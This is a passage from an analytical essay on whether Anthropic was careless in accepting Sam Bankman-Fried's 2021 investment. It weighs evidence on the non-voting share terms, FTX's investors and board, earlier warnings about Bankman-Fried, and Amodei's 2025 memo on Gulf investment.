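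2. Signs that serious also raised doubts about where the money came from.
3. A careful company with those doubts would have investigated the money or turned it down.
4. Anthropic did neither.

Amodei has admitted that he saw warning signs, but the sale of non-voting shares does not show that he thought they were serious. Most founders would gladly sell shares without votes to any investor who would accept them. Even a mild doubt would be enough reason to ask for such terms, especially if the investor doesn't object.

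The argument is weakest where it moves from those signs to the source of the money. Many things about Bankman-Fried could have put off a founder without suggesting theft. Partners at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, for example, learned that he had been playing a video game while he pitched FTX to them, and invested anyway. A founder might reasonably take money from such a person but not want him as a director. If Amodei had instead caught him lying about his businesses, or heard that Alameda kept poor records, he would have had an obvious reason to ask where the money came from.

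Amodei's decision to withhold a vote and a board seat suggests that he was worried about Bankman-Fried's judgement and did not suspect theft. Limiting an investor's power is a proportionate response to the fear that he will meddle, give bad advice or embarrass the company in its boardroom, but non-voting shares would have done little to address a suspicion that the money was stolen.

It was less adequate if Amodei doubted Bankman-Fried's honesty. Anthropic could then have asked for evidence of where the $500 million came from, which would have been a natural question. *Forbes* put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $22.5 billion in October 2021, but most of it was his share of FTX and a digital token that FTX had created, neither of which was easy to turn into $500 million in cash.

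If asked where its money came from, Alameda could plausibly have pointed to its large trading profits and to the crypto lenders willing to lend it billions. A more thorough investigator would have asked for several months of bank statements. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint of December 2022, FTX customers had been sending dollars since 2019 to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Statements from one of those accounts would have shown deposits from many strangers, which should have prompted further questions. But few start-ups would ask a billionaire for bank statements, and Alameda might not have supplied honest figures. Ellison testified that in 2022 she drew up several alternative balance sheets to make Alameda look safer to a lender.

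The lack of any public record is weak evidence that Anthropic did not investigate, because private companies rarely publish their files on investors. Amodei had a good opportunity in 2025 to mention that Anthropic had looked into the money, but Kantrowitz's profile contains no such claim. This counts slightly against the company, though Kantrowitz may have left something out.

The criticism is strongest if Amodei's red flags concerned honesty and Anthropic asked no questions, but neither is established. Even if both were true, Anthropic would have been careless, but a normal inquiry would probably have ended with a reassuring answer and the same $500 million investment.

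### FTX's investors and its board

The best evidence that the fraud was hard to detect is the experience of the firms that bought shares in FTX itself. They could ask for its accounts and question its managers, and they stood to lose their whole investment. Temasek, an investment company owned by the Singapore government, said after the collapse that it had examined FTX from February to October 2021, reviewing audited accounts that showed a profit and interviewing people who knew the business. It invested $275 million and lost all of it. Its examination ended in the same month that Clifton Bay paid Anthropic.

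Bankman-Fried misled FTX's investors, and one of the seven counts on which the jury convicted him was conspiracy to commit securities fraud against them. Anthropic was selling shares to him rather than investing in FTX, so it had less access to FTX's finances than those investors did, and less reason to examine them.

Still, the investors' failure to find problems does not prove that there were none to find. FTX raised $1.9 billion without a working board of directors, according to MacLellan's *Investor Chamath Palihapitiya once advised Sam Bankman-Fried to form a board* (2022). By the time FTX collapsed, its directors were Bankman-Fried and two employees, and they held no meetings. A lawyer was reportedly on the board in 2021, so the board may have looked a little better when Anthropic took the money.

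At least one potential investor noticed that FTX had no board. Chamath Palihapitiya, who runs the venture firm Social Capital, said on a podcast in November 2022 that Bankman-Fried had pitched to his firm the year before. After looking into FTX, Social Capital sent back two pages of suggestions, the first of which was to form a board. Palihapitiya said that someone at FTX then called and told the firm, in cruder words, to get lost. He told this story days after the bankruptcy, when it reflected well on him, and MacLellan got no comment from FTX. Even so, outsiders could find out that FTX had no board.

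Anthropic could have learned about FTX's weak board with a phone call, though this would not have pointed clearly to fraud. MacLellan cites figures published in 2021 by the National Association of Corporate Directors, according to which only about half of private companies' boards had independent members. Antigua and Barbuda, where FTX was incorporated, required just one director. A weak board was a good reason to worry about how Bankman-Fried ran his companies, and a fairly good reason not to want him on another company's board. It could have been one of Amodei's red flags, but he has not said so.

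Bruce Kogut, a professor at Columbia Business School, told MacLellan that start-up investors are too ready to skip basic business practices when they think they have found the next big thing. If he is right, anyone at Anthropic who was reassured by FTX's famous investors was relying on checks that some of those firms may not have made carefully. Those checks also concerned FTX as a business, not the money that Alameda was spending.

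### Warnings inside effective altruism

In March 2023, the journalist Charlotte Alter reported in *TIME* that leaders of the effective altruism movement had been repeatedly warned about Bankman-Fried, beginning in 2018. The warnings came from people who had worked with him in Alameda's first months. Several of them, including the co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, left in spring 2018 after a dispute over how he ran the firm. They described him as dishonest and careless with money and records, and complained about his relationships with staff. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, heard some of these warnings.

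These complaints are more relevant to the source of the money than complaints about Bankman-Fried's manners. When an investor's former colleagues say that he lies and keeps bad accounts, that is a reason to read his bank statements. But the complaints could not have described the later fraud against FTX's customers, because FTX did not exist until 2019. The former employees told Alter that they had not foreseen a crime on that scale.

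There is no public evidence that the warnings reached Anthropic. Alter's article does not report that any of the company's founders received them, and Amodei has not mentioned them. Someone may have passed them on, since Anthropic's early investors came largely from the same movement and mutual acquaintances had introduced Amodei to Bankman-Fried. But people often keep such things to themselves, and leaders who went on working with Bankman-Fried had little reason to spread the complaints.

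The warnings matter more as evidence of what a reputation check could have found. Mac Aulay and her colleagues had left Alameda more than three years before Clifton Bay bought its shares, and Anthropic could have looked for former employees to call. They might not have spoken frankly to a stranger about a billionaire, but if they had, Anthropic would have had a much better reason to examine the money or look for another investor. Calling former employees was probably the most useful check available to Anthropic in 2021 and one of the cheapest.

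### Whether the terms were a response to Bankman-Fried

All of this assumes that Amodei chose the terms because of who Bankman-Fried was. Anthropic has since given similar terms to investors it had no reason to think dishonest. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google owned 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Both stakes are close in size to the 13.56% that Bankman-Fried bought. The restriction on Amazon predated the IPO. Fortune (2026) reported that its earlier holding consisted of $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock and $42.2 billion in notes that could convert into shares.

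Amazon and Google are special cases, however. They sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, so a vote would give each of them a say in a rival's business and attract competition regulators' attention. Lichtenberg compares their investments to Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which also came without votes. These concerns did not apply to Alameda, a crypto trading firm. Amazon and Google also invested after Bankman-Fried, so their terms are not evidence of Anthropic's normal practice in 2021.

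Anthropic had another reason to limit investors' votes. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, its leaders had no shares with extra votes until the company prepared for its stock market listing. Founders with ten votes a share can sell a large voting stake and stay in control. Anthropic's founders could not rely on that in 2021, so every voting share they sold weakened their control. They might have asked anyone investing $500 million to accept non-voting shares.

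Some other investors did get votes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes provisions that gave the Series A investors a say over the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. One way to change the trust's powers required approval from a majority of the Series A shares, as well as majorities of the founders' voting shares and the other voting preferred stock. Non-voting preferred shares did not count. The Series A investors, who had supplied $124 million, therefore had more power over Anthropic's governance than a non-voting investor who had supplied $500 million.

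Investors with voting preferred shares also elect a director. The pseudonymous writer loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), identifies that director as Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, the venture firm that led the Series C in 2023. Under earlier versions of the certificate, loops notes, Anthropic needed the approval of either this director or 61% of the board for certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement. If the seat existed in 2021, voting shares might have let Clifton Bay fill it on its own, because it probably held most of the preferred stock. Denying Bankman-Fried a vote may therefore also have kept him off the board.

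The best support for Amodei's explanation is that Spark got a director after leading the Series C, while Bankman-Fried did not get one after leading the larger Series B. This is consistent with distrust but doesn't prove it, because venture firms sit on boards as part of their job, and Bankman-Fried had two companies to run and may not have wanted the work.

Comparing investors within the Series B would be more informative. Anthropic had already accepted Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as voting shareholders in the Series A, and it would help to know whether their Series B shares also had votes.

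The terms of those smaller purchases are not public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists charter documents and an investors' rights agreement among the contracts that Anthropic published with its listing. These date from long after the FTX estate sold its shares, so they are a poor guide to what each investor agreed to in 2021. For now, the lack of voting rights is weak evidence that Amodei suspected anything, and the lack of a board seat is only slightly stronger evidence.

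### Amodei's 2025 memo on Gulf money

In July 2025, the same month as his remarks about Bankman-Fried, Amodei explained to Anthropic's staff in a memo obtained by *WIRED* why the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about that, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more in available capital, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its competitors without it.

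Amodei wanted to take the Gulf investors' money but give them a purely financial interest, which is roughly what he says he gave Bankman-Fried. But he wrote that investors who might put in more money later would still have some "soft power" over Anthropic, and that the company would have to hold firm if they asked for favours.

The memo makes his account of 2021 more believable, since it shows him taking the same approach with another investor he had doubts about. It could also have influenced that account, because he was defending the practice of taking money from people he did not trust when he described doing this with Bankman-Fried.

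What Amodei wrote about investment from governments whose wealth comes largely from oil and gas offers little help with the complaint that Anthropic should have checked where Alameda's money came from. He was concerned with who would profit from the investment and what influence they would gain. He did not discuss how a company should deal with an investor whose money might belong to someone else.

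Gulf money had already gone into Anthropic shares through the FTX estate's sale. Blockworks reported that ATIC agreed to pay nearly $500 million for about 16 million shares. That money went to FTX's creditors, whereas the memo concerned money that Anthropic would raise for itself. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round in September 2025.
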